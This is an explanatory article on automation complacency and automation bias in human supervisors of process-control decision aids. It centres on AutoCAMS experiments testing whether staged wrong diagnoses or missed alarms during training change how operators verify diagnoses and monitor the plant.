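# Experiencing automation failures in training and later complacency in process control

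## Complacency, automation bias and the simulated life-support plant

Automation complacency is the tendency of people who supervise a reliable automatic system to check it less than their task requires. Much of the early research concerned aircraft cockpits, but the problem can arise wherever a person's main job is to oversee a machine that nearly always works, as in a chemical plant or a power grid control room. When the machine does fail, the supervisor is often the last safeguard and may no longer be checking it.

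Instructors can warn trainees that the automation is fallible. They can also make it fail during training, which is called failure exposure. Between 2006 and 2016, a small group of laboratory experiments, most of them on a simulated spacecraft life-support plant named AutoCAMS, tested whether people who had experienced failures in training checked more carefully afterwards. The answer matters to power grid operators, among others. Their energy management system (EMS), the control-room software that monitors and analyses the transmission network, gives them alarms, assessments and recommended actions that are usually right.

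### Complacency, automation bias and two kinds of error

The automation in these experiments is a decision aid, a system that alerts an operator to a fault, diagnoses it or recommends a response. Suppose an operator supervises the cooling circuit of a chemical reactor with an aid that monitors flows and temperatures, raises an alarm when one of them leaves its range, and displays a probable cause. Every alarm for months has been correct, and the operator has gradually stopped opening the flow and temperature displays except after an alarm, and then opens only one or two. This is complacency, which here means checking less information than the task requires, not laziness or a contented state of mind.

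When a pump weakens and the diagnostic aid raises no alarm, researchers call the automation failure a miss. An operator who relies on the alarm and notices nothing until the reactor overheats has made an omission error, which means failing to notice a problem because the aid did not announce it. If the aid raises an alarm and displays "blocked valve" when the valve is sound and a flow sensor has broken, the failure is a false diagnosis. An operator who then orders a new valve has made a commission error, which means following an aid's wrong advice. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trace the two errors to the aid's two functions, raising alarms and giving advice. People can rely too heavily on either or both.

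Automation bias is the habit of relying on an aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described it in 1996 as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010, *Misuse of automation*). Seeking and processing can fail separately. The operator of the cooling circuit might order the new valve without opening the flow display, which is both automation bias and complacency. Or the operator might open every display, see that the readings contradict the aid, and follow the aid anyway. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, regard only this second case as a decision bias in the strict sense. The operator might also open the right displays out of routine but take in nothing from them,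 which both papers call "looking-but-not-seeing".

The ideas of complacency and automation bias developed in separate literatures. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that they overlap and that attention is central to each. They argue that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. They found that it affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not remove it. They also concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, though exposing trainees to automation failures is an obvious candidate for an exception.

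### Missed failures as evidence of complacency

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance, in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Their 40 participants worked on a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did a manual tracking task, keeping a drifting marker on target by hand, and managed the fuel. An automatic routine performed a third task, detecting malfunctions in the aircraft's systems, and the participants had to catch any it missed.

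The experimenters varied the routine's reliability, defined as the percentage of malfunctions it detected. Reliability stayed low or high for some participants and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes under automation, people with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting the routine's failures than people with variable reliability. But when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and changes in reliability made no difference.

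People with no other task monitor reliable automation well enough, at least for the length of a laboratory session, so any experiment on complacency has to give its participants competing work. The result may also suggest why exposure to failures might help, since people whose automation kept varying in reliability continued to detect its failures.

The experimenters, however, counted detected and undetected failures and did not record how often anyone monitored the system. They attributed the undetected failures to complacency, an explanation with a logical weakness. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, find three elements in most definitions of complacency: a person monitors an automated system, monitors it less often than is optimal or than some norm requires, and performs badly as a result. If a researcher infers the poor monitoring from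 the bad performance, the reasoning is circular, because the bad performance is both what complacency is supposed to explain and the only evidence of it.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made a stronger version of this objection in *Attention and Complacency* (2000). A supervisor with many instruments cannot watch them all at once. How often each should be checked depends on how quickly it can go wrong, how likely it is to do so and how serious a missed problem would be. An automatic system that rarely fails should be checked rarely, so even a supervisor who divides attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when it fails, and will find the failure late or not at all. Neither a missed failure nor infrequent checking is therefore enough to show complacency. Showing it requires an independent normative standard for how much checking the task warrants, and evidence that the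 operator fell below it. Moray and Inagaki call sampling that meets the standard "eutactic".

They had a practical worry as well as a logical one. To call someone complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" (quoted in *Complacency*, by the aviation-safety consultancy Aerossurance), when the fault may lie with the system's designer.

Whether the same data show complacency can depend on the standard used to judge monitoring. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, modelled the best way to distribute looks in a flight simulation with one automated task, penalised every departure from it, and applied the model to data from an earlier experiment. According to the model, the best strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability. People whose automation was constantly and highly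 reliable monitored less efficiently than they should have, which is consistent with complacency. However, their monitoring grew more efficient over the sessions. Complacency should deepen as people get used to reliable automation, so Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that the trend was inconsistent with it.

The 1993 finding still stands, since the failures did go undetected, but these points limit what trainers can learn from it. If operators already divide their checks well, a course that makes them check the automation more will make them check something else less. An experiment can test whether they do only by recording their checks and comparing them with a standard that does not depend on whether they caught the failure.

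### The AutoCAMS plant

Researchers can do both with AutoCAMS. It is based on the Cabin Air Management System, a simulation that Hockey, Wastell and Sauer developed in the 1990s to study how stress affects complex work. Later researchers added automation, and Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology revised the program again as AutoCAMS 2.0. The versions differ slightly, and the description below follows Manzey and colleagues' account of 2.0 unless it names another version.

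The operator sits at a screen that shows the life-support system of a remote space capsule. Five subsystems control oxygen, nitrogen (and with it cabin pressure), carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. Normally each subsystem keeps its values within a target range without the operator's intervention. Nine faults can disrupt this control, all in the oxygen or nitrogen subsystem. A valve may block, leak or stick open, a sensor may become defective, or the valve that mixes the gases may break down.

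When the system detects a fault, a red master alarm lights up and a counter shows the seconds since the fault began. The operator must then find the specific cause, because each cause requires a different repair order from the maintenance menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the operator controls the affected subsystem by hand through another menu. If the repair order was correct, the alarm turns green and the plant runs automatically again. If it was wrong, the alarm stays red and the operator must keep controlling the subsystem by hand until a correct repair is complete. An operator who makes a commission error therefore spends extra time and effort on the fault, and can soon tell from the red alarm that the repair order was wrong.

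The decision aid in AutoCAMS is the Automated Fault Identification and Recovery Agent (AFIRA). Its simplest version adds a diagnosis to the master alarm and leaves the rest to the operator. A fuller version also lists the actions for the operator to take. The most automated version displays the diagnosis and the plan, then carries out every step once the operator confirms both. In every version, the operator decides whether to accept the diagnosis.

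The operator can check a diagnosis against the plant's raw readings, which are the tank levels, the flow rates through the valves, and a history graph for each subsystem. In the version that Bahner and colleagues used, each graph covers the past four minutes. The readings are hidden until the operator clicks on a tank, flow meter or graph, and each click shows the reading for 10 seconds.

The operator also has two other tasks throughout. Every 60 seconds, the operator must remember, without a prompt, to look up the carbon dioxide value and enter it in a field. An entry counts as punctual only if it is made within five seconds of the full minute. The operator must also click on a "communication link" icon as fast as possible whenever it appears, which happens at random intervals about twice a minute. Participants are told that this checks the connection with the spacecraft. Both tasks compete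 with the oxygen readings for the operator's attention, so time spent on those readings may make the next carbon dioxide entry late. Parasuraman and colleagues had found no complacency without such competition.

The participants in the Berlin experiments were engineering students who were new to AutoCAMS. Before working with AFIRA, they spent at least four hours in a training session learning to identify and manage the faults by hand. Manzey and colleagues then tested their participants' knowledge of the procedures, while Reichenbach and colleagues required theirs to pass a 45-minute trial. The experimenters also told every participant that AFIRA could be wrong and that they should check its diagnoses. Participants who accepted a diagnosis without checking it were therefore unlikely to have done so out of ignorance.

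In the first of two experiments reported in 2012, Manzey and colleagues tested 56 students in four groups of 14. One group worked by hand throughout. The other three each used one version of AFIRA for three blocks of 40 minutes, with six faults to a block. Without an aid, the groups' first repair orders had been correct for 81 to 87 per cent of faults. With AFIRA, the figure rose to about 100 per cent, and people with the most automated version chose a repair in 21 seconds on average, compared with 28 for the other two versions.

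AFIRA diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then, near the end, gave a wrong diagnosis for an extra one. The experimenters wanted to observe the first-failure effect, the tendency to handle an aid's first failure worse than its later ones. Eighteen of the 42 people with an aid followed the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 without one identified the fault correctly. The fault was therefore not especially hard, and the wrong advice misled people. The share who followed it ranged from 36 to 50 per cent across the three versions, a difference well within chance for groups of this size.

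### From clicks to a verification score

In an ordinary control room the gauges are always visible, so researchers who want to know which ones operators look at must track their eyes. Merritt and colleagues cite several experiments that did so, including one in which people who missed automation errors had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process. AutoCAMS provides similar information without eye tracking. It shows a reading only after the operator clicks on it, and its log records every reading the operator opened and when. Each reading disappears after 10 seconds, so looking at it again takes another click, which is also logged.

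Clicking takes more effort than glancing, so people may check less in AutoCAMS than they would at a panel of visible gauges. The absolute amount of checking in these experiments is therefore weak evidence of how much operators check in real control rooms. Comparisons between groups that use the same screen are more reliable.

For the reason Moray and Inagaki gave, a list of clicks can't measure complacency without a standard to compare it with. The Berlin researchers derived their standard from a task analysis, working out what an operator would have to look at to confirm the diagnosis of each fault. Every fault produces its own pattern of symptoms, and some patterns are more alike than others. Two readings are enough to confirm the simplest faults, while faults of medium complexity need three or four. For the most complex faults, two readings leave two possible causes, and the operator has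 to intervene in the plant twice to tell them apart.

With that list in hand, the verification score is a simple fraction:

**verification score = needed readings opened before acting ÷ readings needed**

If diagnosing a fault requires four readings, such as the oxygen tank level, two flow rates and a history graph, an operator who opens the tank level and both flow rates before sending the repair order scores 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. Opening the tank level again or looking at the unrelated humidity graph does not change the score. A score of 1 means a complete check, and 0 means that the operator acted on AFIRA's diagnosis without checking it. For the most complex faults, the two interventions count as steps along with the two readings, so an operator who opens both readings but skips the interventions scores 0.5.

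The score treats all needed readings as equal, though they may not be equally informative. The relation between readings often distinguishes two similar faults. If only the history graph would have exposed AFIRA's mistake, the operator who scored 0.75 without checking it is no better protected than a colleague who scored 0.

Manzey and colleagues calculated the score in two ways, one covering every reading that could help in checking a diagnosis and the other only the readings that were strictly necessary. Over the three blocks with a reliable aid, people opened fewer and fewer of the merely useful readings, so by the broader score alone they seemed to be growing complacent. But their score on the necessary readings held steady, at an average of 93.5 per cent. They had learned which readings they could leave out, which resembles the growing efficiency that Bagheri and Jamieson had found.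 Without a standard for which readings were necessary, a count of clicks would have misrepresented this efficiency as complacency.

The effort of checking still affected the average score, which fell from 97.6 per cent for the simplest faults to 93.1 for those of medium complexity and 91.1 for the most complex. On the most complex faults, people with the most automated version of AFIRA completed significantly fewer steps than the other two groups. Most of them opened the two readings but tended to skip the interventions, which were the laborious part of the check and were needed to tell which of two causes was the true one.

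The choice between the two versions of the score also affects comparisons between experiments. Bahner and colleagues divided by the number of "relevant" readings in 2008, while Reichenbach and colleagues divided by the number of necessary ones in 2010. Because the denominators differ, a lower average in the earlier paper need not mean that its participants were more complacent. Comparisons between groups within one experiment do not have this problem.

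The task analysis only partly provides the kind of standard that Moray and Inagaki had in mind. It establishes which readings are sufficient to confirm a diagnosis, but not that a full check is worth the effort every time, when the aid is nearly always right and the carbon dioxide entry is due in four seconds. A strict follower of their argument could say that an operator who scores 0.75 under such conditions has made a sensible trade-off. The best reply is that the experimenters explicitly told participants to check AFIRA's diagnoses before acting on them. A score below 1 is at least a shortfall from the task as set, and the measure is no longer circular because the score does not depend on whether AFIRA was right.

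The score also measures only whether people opened the readings, not whether they understood them. The 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis came from groups that had opened, on average, more than nine-tenths of the necessary readings on the earlier faults. A high average can hide a few people who hardly check, and some people may have opened the right readings without taking them in. Reichenbach and colleagues questioned participants straight after the aid failed about what they had seen, because clicks alone cannot show whether someone noticed the contradiction and overruled it or never noticed it.

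### Monitoring while no alarm is showing

Verification can be scored only when AFIRA gives a diagnosis, so the score cannot be used to study misses. In a miss AFIRA displays nothing, and only an operator who checks the plant while all seems well can catch the fault. People may behave quite differently with and without a diagnosis. An operator might check every diagnosis carefully but never look at the oxygen level between alarms. Research on simple warning systems distinguishes compliance, which is acting on a warning, from reliance, which is taking no precautions when there is no warning.

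Bahner and colleagues therefore added a second measure for the quiet periods. They counted the readings that a participant opened during the last 120 seconds before each fault and expressed the count as clicks per minute. Fewer clicks meant that the participant was relying more on the alarm. In their version of AutoCAMS, the operator clicks an icon to acknowledge that the plant is in a critical state. They recorded a miss, or omission error, if a participant had not clicked the icon by the time a value passed the outer boundary of its target range.

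Clicks per minute is a cruder measure than the verification score because it ignores which readings the operator opened. Checking the same tank 15 times counts as much as making 15 checks across the whole plant. No task analysis established a correct rate for comparison, either. That rate would depend on how fast a hidden fault can push a value out of range and how often AFIRA misses a fault, both of which Moray and Inagaki said a standard must include. A lower click rate between alarms therefore shows that one group is monitoring less than another, but isn't enough to show that it is monitoring too little.

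## Training with wrong diagnoses and training with missed alarms

AFIRA raises alarms and diagnoses their causes, and it can fail at either, so a trainer who wants to expose trainees to failures has to decide which kind to stage. The choice would hardly matter if operators trusted or distrusted the aid as a whole. Earlier experiments had found that even one failure can sharply reduce people's trust in automation, and people who trust an aid less should check all of its work more closely. But operators may instead judge each function separately. Trainees who saw wrong diagnoses would then learn to check diagnoses, and those who saw missed faults would learn to watch the plant between alarms, but neither lesson would help with the other kind of failure.

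The Berlin group ran two AutoCAMS experiments on this question, each with 24 participants. During training, AFIRA gave wrong diagnoses in one experiment and missed faults in the other. Both experiments compared an exposed group, which experienced the failures in training, with a warned group, which only heard from the experimenters that AFIRA could fail. Since both groups knew that AFIRA was fallible, any difference between them should come from having experienced the failures.

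### Wrong diagnoses in training

Manzey, Bahner and Hüper first reported the experiment with wrong diagnoses in 2006, and a journal article followed in 2008. In the test after training, the experimenters recorded how fully each participant checked the diagnoses. They also made AFIRA give wrong advice to see who would follow it.

The exposed group checked AFIRA's diagnoses more thoroughly than the group that was only warned, which checked less than it should have. The researchers recommended exposure to failures as a way to reduce complacency, though they cautioned that it might not prevent it completely. People who followed the wrong advice tended to be those who had checked least, but some who checked poorly still avoided the error. An operator who usually skips readings may happen to open the one that contradicts the aid.

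Bahner and colleagues report that when AFIRA displayed no fault, the exposed group monitored the plant no more than the warned group. People who had learned to doubt AFIRA's diagnoses apparently still trusted it to alert them to faults. But the researchers had not predicted this finding, and they thought it too weak to interpret clearly. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest increase in monitoring.

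Not everyone counts this kind of result as a success. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a 2017 paper on software that helps clinicians catch prescribing errors, lists exposure to automation failures among the remedies for automation bias that have had little success. The disagreement is partly about what a remedy has to achieve. Participants in the Berlin experiment checked more after the training, but Bahner and colleagues don't mention a fall in commission errors, and a hospital cares about checking only because it wants fewer wrong prescriptions. But the prescribing paper notes that people who verify more make fewer commission errors, so training that increases verification should help to some extent, provided that people take in the information they open.

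### Missed faults in training

Bahner and colleagues designed the experiment with missed faults as a counterpart to the earlier one, and this time they stated their hypotheses in advance. They predicted that misses in training would make people monitor more between alarms and commit fewer omission errors, but would not affect their checking of diagnoses or the number of commission errors. Half of the hypotheses predicted no effect, so the researchers could now test what had been an accidental finding in the earlier experiment.

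They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who had not followed the prescribed procedure for detecting faults, leaving 23. After the usual manual practice session, the students came back on another day to train with AFIRA and then take the test. The training consisted of three 20-minute units with ten faults in total. For the warned group, AFIRA announced and correctly diagnosed all ten. For the exposed group, it missed two and correctly diagnosed the other eight.

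Trainees cannot learn from a fault that AFIRA misses if they never notice it themselves, so the experimenters asked participants to write down every fault that occurred and told them after each unit how well they had done. A trainee who had overlooked a fault learned of it within about 20 minutes. This feedback was part of the exposed group's training and may account for some of the benefit. It is unclear from the paper's description of the procedure whether the warned group kept the same records. Even if they did, the records could not have shown them that AFIRA had missed a fault, because it had not missed any.

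The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults, on the same schedule for everyone:

| Faults | What AFIRA did |
|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | Announced and diagnosed them correctly |
| 10 | Missed the fault |
| 11 and 12 | Announced and diagnosed them correctly |
| 13 | Missed the fault |
| 14 | Announced the fault but named the wrong cause |

The experimenters used the first nine faults to measure how people behaved when the aid was working well. In the last two minutes before each of these faults, the exposed group opened an average of 19.06 readings per minute and the warned group 14.43. The exposed group monitored about a third more, although the difference only just reached statistical significance. The experimenters found no change in either group's rate over the nine faults, so the exposed group showed no sign of relaxing during this run of correct alarms, which lasted about an hour if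 the faults were evenly spaced.

The paper reports no results for the carbon dioxide entries or the communication icon, so it is unclear whether the additional monitoring was worthwhile. Participants may have made the extra clicks in spare time or taken time from other work to make them. Moray and Inagaki stressed this trade-off between monitoring and other tasks.

### The first miss and the second

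The groups differed most clearly at fault 10, when AFIRA failed for the first time in the test: 80 per cent of the warned group made an omission error, compared with 18.2 per cent of the exposed group. At fault 13, the next fault AFIRA missed, the rate fell to 22.2 per cent in the warned group and stayed at 18.2 per cent in the exposed group.

These percentages can't all refer to the same people. The experimenters split the 24 recruits evenly between the two groups and later excluded one person, so one group must have had 12 members and the other 11. With groups that size, 18.2 per cent can only be 2 people out of 11, 80 per cent 8 out of 10, and 22.2 per cent 2 out of 9. So the figures for the first miss leave out at least one member of the warned group, and those for the second leave out at least two, for reasons the paper does not give.

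The gap at the first miss is wide enough to persist even if every missing member of the warned group caught the fault and every missing member of the exposed group overlooked it, which is the assumption least favourable to the exposed group. The experimenters' one-tailed test would then still give a probability of only about 3 per cent for so large a difference arising by chance, compared with less than 1 per cent for the published figures.

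The warned group's omission errors fell from 8 in 10 at AFIRA's first miss (fault 10) to 2 in 9 at its second (fault 13), about the level of the exposed group. The warned group had no further training between the two misses, during which AFIRA handled two faults correctly. The group had learned roughly as much from one failure on the job as the exposed group had from two staged failures with feedback.

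Fault 13 may have been easier to notice than fault 10. The exposed group's results give some reason to doubt this, since 2 of its 11 members missed each fault, but a group that made so few errors on fault 10 had little room to improve on fault 13. The timing also favoured the warned group, because the lesson of fault 10 was still fresh. These results can't show how the warned group would have done if the next missed alarm had come a month later.

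If operators learn so quickly from a real failure, training can only spare them the first one. That may be very valuable in a chemical plant, where the first fault that the alarm system misses may wreck the reactor, and an operator may work for years before encountering it. In AutoCAMS, an overlooked fault leads only to a bad mark in the log file, so staged failures let trainees make that first mistake where it does no harm. However, two of the 11 exposed participants still overlooked the first miss in the test, within hours of a training session that had contained two misses.

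It is also not entirely clear how the training worked. Bahner and colleagues found no significant difference in prior monitoring between the people who caught the first miss and those who did not, which gives little support to the obvious explanation that exposed trainees noticed more because they monitored more. However, with about ten people on each side, the comparison may have been too small to detect a real difference. The exposed trainees may also have learned what an unannounced fault looks like, or which tanks and flows to watch for one, and neither lesson would necessarily change the number of clicks.

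### The wrong diagnosis at the end

Missed alarms in training had no measurable effect on how people treated AFIRA's diagnoses. Over the first nine faults, participants opened about 60 per cent of the readings relevant to checking each diagnosis, with no significant difference between the groups and no significant change over time. At fault 14, AFIRA gave a wrong diagnosis, and 17 of the 23 participants (74 per cent) followed it. The errors were split almost equally between the two groups.

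By that point AFIRA had missed two faults in the test, and the exposed group had seen it miss two more in training. These four missed alarms had not made the exposed group noticeably warier of the diagnosis. The warned group had just shown, at fault 13, that it could learn quickly from a failure, but it had learned about the alarm, and this gave no visible protection against wrong advice.

The people who rejected the wrong diagnosis had checked earlier diagnoses more thoroughly than those who followed it. Over the first nine faults, the six who rejected it had opened an average of 89 per cent of the relevant readings, compared with 49 per cent for the 17 who followed it. The earlier experiment also linked poor checking to commission errors. This difference in checking was much larger than the difference in monitoring between the exposed and warned groups.

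Poor checking does not explain every commission error. About 80 per cent of the people who followed the wrong diagnosis had skipped some relevant readings just before doing so. The other 20 per cent, three or four people, had opened every reading they needed to prove AFIRA wrong and sent its repair order anyway. Training that only makes people open more readings would not have helped them.

The two kinds of error also seemed unrelated within individuals. People who followed the wrong diagnosis had monitored the plant between alarms about as much as those who rejected it, and had made no more omission errors. Bahner and colleagues concluded that omission and commission errors are independent. That is a strong conclusion to draw from 23 people, only six of whom avoided the commission error, but the data don't support the idea that some operators are complacent about everything the aid does.

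### An effect limited to the function that failed

Taken together, the two experiments form a neat cross:

| Failure met in training | Checking of diagnoses | Monitoring between alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses | Increased | No increase found |
| Missed faults | No difference found | Increased |

This crossed pattern of results rules out some simple explanations. If failures in training had merely made people more alert, or more eager to please an experimenter who had caught them out, they should have checked more of everything. With only one experiment, one of the two measures might have seemed too insensitive to register any effect of training, but each measure registered an effect in one of the experiments. Bahner and colleagues concluded that the effect of a failure is specific to the function that failed, and that people who find one function unreliable do not therefore doubt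 the whole system.

The results support the claim that a failure mainly affects how people use the function that failed, but they do not establish that it has no effect on the other function. The researchers found no difference in two cells of the table, but groups of about 12 can be too small to reveal a modest effect. They also did not test directly whether misses in training changed monitoring more than they changed the checking of diagnoses, which would have required a common scale for clicks per minute and shares of readings.

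A specific response to failure is also sensible. In the training with misses, AFIRA announced only eight of ten faults but diagnosed all eight correctly. A trainee who concluded that only the alarm needed watching had read the evidence accurately. Trust researchers call this functional specificity, which means that a person's trust in each part of a system depends on that part's reliability. Bahner and colleagues regard it as desirable because without it an operator could not trust each function to the right degree.

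Trainees judge the aid by what the trainer shows them. If a course stages only missed alarms, every diagnosis they see is correct, and the course can unintentionally teach them not to check diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues therefore advise trainers to include failures of every automated function. Neither of their experiments gave the same trainees both missed alarms and wrong diagnoses, so the experiments do not show that a combined course works.

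The exposed group may have done better than the warned group because it had more precise information about AFIRA's failures, not because it had experienced them. The experimenters told the warned group only that AFIRA might fail. The exposed group also learned that it failed by overlooking faults, and that it overlooked about one in five. Separating the two explanations would have required a third group that met no failures but received a precise warning, such as "the alarm misses about two faults in ten, so look at the tank levels when it is silent". If that warning worked as well as exposure, the benefit would come from better information rather than from experience. Until someone makes that comparison, the experiments show only that exposure is better than a vague warning.

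### Reliance and compliance

Meyer's distinction between reliance and compliance, drawn in 2004 in work on simple warning systems, offers a way to understand the pattern. The owner of a smoke detector relies on it by sleeping well while it is silent, and complies with it by leaving the house when it sounds. If the detector once failed to sound during a fire, the owner has reason to sleep less well, but no reason to ignore the alarm when it does sound. A detector that goes off whenever someone makes toast gives its owner a reason to ignore the alarm, but not to check for smoke while it is silent.

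Bahner and colleagues saw the same division in their data. Neglecting the plant between alarms corresponds to reliance, and accepting a diagnosis without checking it corresponds to compliance. Misses in training reduced reliance, and wrong diagnoses reduced compliance. Several studies of warning systems had suggested that misses and false alarms affect people's behaviour differently, which gives the specific effect some support from outside AutoCAMS. Bahner and colleagues noted, however, that researchers still debated whether reliance and compliance are fully independent even in those simpler systems.

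A false diagnosis from AFIRA differs from a false alarm, such as a smoke detector responding to toast, because a real fault is present and only the diagnosed cause is wrong. An operator who distrusts the diagnosis must still respond to the alarm and find the cause by hand. Complying with AFIRA therefore means both treating the alarm as real and accepting the diagnosis, and the training with wrong diagnoses gave people a reason to reject only the diagnosis. Neither experiment trained people on alarms for faults that did not exist. Such alarms might teach people to distrust the diagnosis too, or only to respond more slowly, but the AutoCAMS results do not indicate which is more likely.

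### When distrust spreads between functions

In an older experiment, reported in *Trust in automation. Part II*, Muir and Moray (1996) studied operators' trust in the automation of a simulated process plant. Distrust in one function of an automatic component spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component or to other systems. AFIRA looks very much like one component with two functions, so this result would predict that missed alarms make people doubt its diagnoses as well. Bahner and colleagues acknowledged that their results clearly conflict with that finding.

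The details of the older task may explain some of the conflict. Lee (2020) describes the task and repeats it with new participants in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*. Operators ran a simulated milk pasteurisation plant and could set its pump rate by hand or leave this to an automatic controller. The pump's control could be faulty, so that it pumped at a different rate from the one requested, or its display could be faulty, so that it showed the wrong rate. In Lee's version, each fault could be absent, constant (10 per cent too high) or random, and every participant worked with all nine combinations.

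An operator who requests a rate of 50 and sees 55 on the display cannot tell from that number alone whether the pump or the display is wrong. Doubting both is a reasonable response to ambiguous evidence, and does not necessarily mean that distrust spreads without evidence. Failures are easier to tell apart in AutoCAMS. When AFIRA misses a fault, the raw readings still show it, and the miss has no bearing on whether the next diagnosis will be correct. When AFIRA gives a diagnosis, the operator soon learns whether it was right by seeing whether the repair works. Operators can therefore judge AFIRA's alarms and diagnoses separately, which the pump's operators could not do with the pump and its display. This explanation fits both results, but no one has tested it by varying how easily people can tell which function has failed.

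The experiments also measured different things. Muir and Moray asked operators to rate their trust, while Bahner and colleagues counted the readings that people opened. Muir and Moray found that operators monitored the automation more when they trusted it less, so a large loss of trust in AFIRA's diagnoses should have shown up in the verification scores. But a participant who had seen AFIRA miss a fault might have trusted its diagnoses only a little less, and still not thought it worth the time to check them more fully.

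Attempts to repeat the pump experiment have not settled whether distrust spreads from one function to another. In the first of two replications in the thesis, Lee tested 12 students but excluded three whose simulated plants had crashed. Random display errors lowered the remaining nine students' overall trust in the pump from about 83 to 75 on a 100-point scale. But when they rated the pump's control and its display separately, none of the differences between conditions was significant. Because the students did not reliably lose trust even in the faulty function, the replication could not show whether such a loss would spread to the other one.

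In an online atlas of replication studies, FORRT's entry on *Trust in automation. Part II* lists one replication, published by Lee and colleagues in 2021, and records its outcome as "failed". Lee's main disagreement with Muir and Moray was about how trust develops, so the outcome should not count as evidence against the spread of distrust. In the original experiment, faith in the machine's future behaviour best predicted operators' trust at first, whereas Lee found that the machine's perceived dependability was the best predictor from the start.

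For an aid like AFIRA, the Berlin experiments are the better guide because they used such an aid and measured what people checked. Their result may not apply to an aid whose failures are harder to trace. If operators can't tell whether an alarm system, a diagnostic program or a shared sensor is at fault, a single failure may well make them doubt all three.

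## One early failure followed by two hours of reliable advice

The trainees who had seen AFIRA miss faults took the test within hours, and AFIRA then handled only nine faults correctly before failing again. A real aid may work for so long between failures that its operators have good reason to relax. Manzey and colleagues studied this problem in the second of their two experiments, which Reichenbach and colleagues had first reported in 2010. AFIRA gave half of the participants a wrong diagnosis for their first fault. It then gave everyone correct diagnoses for up to two hours, followed by a wrong one.

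The early failure came at the start of the working session, after participants had finished their training and begun what they took to be the experiment proper, and no instructor presented it as a lesson. The experiment therefore shows how long one failure on the job affects people, but it is only indirect evidence about failures that a trainer builds into a course.

### Full checks that did not help

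The first experiment in the 2012 paper is the baseline, because none of its participants had seen AFIRA fail before it gave a wrong diagnosis. Of the 42 people with an aid, 18 followed that diagnosis. According to the click logs, 11 of these 18 had opened every reading they needed to prove AFIRA wrong, so most had not stopped checking. The other seven had skipped at least one reading. On average, the people who were misled had checked about as completely as the people who were not.

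While AFIRA was right, everyone spent about the same time on each reading. When it was wrong, the people who caught the mistake slowed down sharply, presumably because a reading did not fit and they stopped to work out why. The people who followed the wrong diagnosis kept to their usual pace, perhaps because nothing on the screen had surprised them.

Manzey and colleagues inferred that most of these people had not noticed the contradiction, because someone who sees conflicting evidence and decides to trust the aid anyway should need some extra time to decide. A lack of understanding also seemed unlikely, since the participants were well trained and the readings clearly contradicted AFIRA. But timing is indirect evidence of what a person has noticed, and the researchers did not consider it conclusive. They planned to ask people in the second experiment what they had seen.

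The first experiment also showed why people come to rely on an aid like AFIRA. Users reported a lower workload, and those with the most automated version quickly became better at entering the carbon dioxide values on time. That version also controlled the oxygen level better during faults. But when the experimenters switched AFIRA off for the last 40 minutes, people who had used the other two versions controlled the oxygen by hand better than they had at the start, while users of the most automated version did slightly worse. They were no worse at diagnosing faults. An operator who catches a wrong diagnosis may therefore still be out of practice at the manual control that has to follow. Manzey and colleagues used this most automated version in the second experiment.

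### A failure on the first fault

The 88 participants came to the laboratory on three days. On the first day, they learned to manage seven kinds of fault by hand, and on the second, they had to pass the 45-minute trial. On the third day, the experimenters introduced AFIRA with a short practice run in which every diagnosis was correct, and gave the usual warning to check each diagnosis.

The experimenters then randomly assigned the participants to four groups of 22. Two groups worked for one 30-minute block, in which AFIRA diagnosed five faults correctly, and two worked for four such blocks, with 20 correct diagnoses. Within each pair, only one group began with a false diagnosis. Every session ended with a false diagnosis, which was the first failure for half the participants and the second for the rest.

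Everyone had been told that the session would last five blocks, so nobody could tell when it was about to end. This precaution kept people in the short groups from changing how they worked as the end approached, and it meant that everyone still expected more work when the final failure occurred.

The simulation stopped as soon as a participant accepted or rejected the final diagnosis. The experimenters then asked which fault AFIRA had named, which readings the participant had opened, and how the critical readings related to one another. By comparing the answers with the click log, they could distinguish participants who had not opened the readings from those who had opened them without taking them in.

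They also asked participants to rate their trust on a ten-point scale before each block and at the end ("How much did you trust in the assistance system AFIRA?"). They hid this question among 18 questions about all the parts of AutoCAMS so that participants would not guess its importance and answer to please the experimenters.

Neither paper reports how many of the 44 people who experienced the early failure were fooled by it. This matters for training because people may learn more from being fooled than from catching the aid's mistake. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, found some support for this idea with a much simpler task. Their 75 participants tried to recognise pictures they had seen earlier, received a recommendation from an aid, gave a final answer and rated their trust, 40 times in all. A wrong recommendation lowered trust more when the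 person's final answer was also wrong. If the same holds in AutoCAMS, the early failure will have lowered trust more among people who ordered the wrong repair than among those who noticed the aid's mistake, and the published averages combine the two groups.

### Trust recovered slowly

The researchers tracked trust over time in the two groups with long sessions. Both groups began with high ratings. In the group without an early failure, trust rose further over the first three blocks, then fell at the final failure to slightly below its starting level, despite AFIRA's two hours of good advice.

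In the other group, trust dropped sharply after the early failure and was still low at the end of the first block, even though AFIRA had by then been right five times in a row. It climbed slowly over the next ten correct diagnoses but never reached the level of the group that had seen no failure. The second failure lowered it again, though by less than the first. Similarly, *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, a 2026 paper on human-robot collaboration, cites an experiment by Nesset and colleagues in which trust fell most steeply after a robot's first failure.

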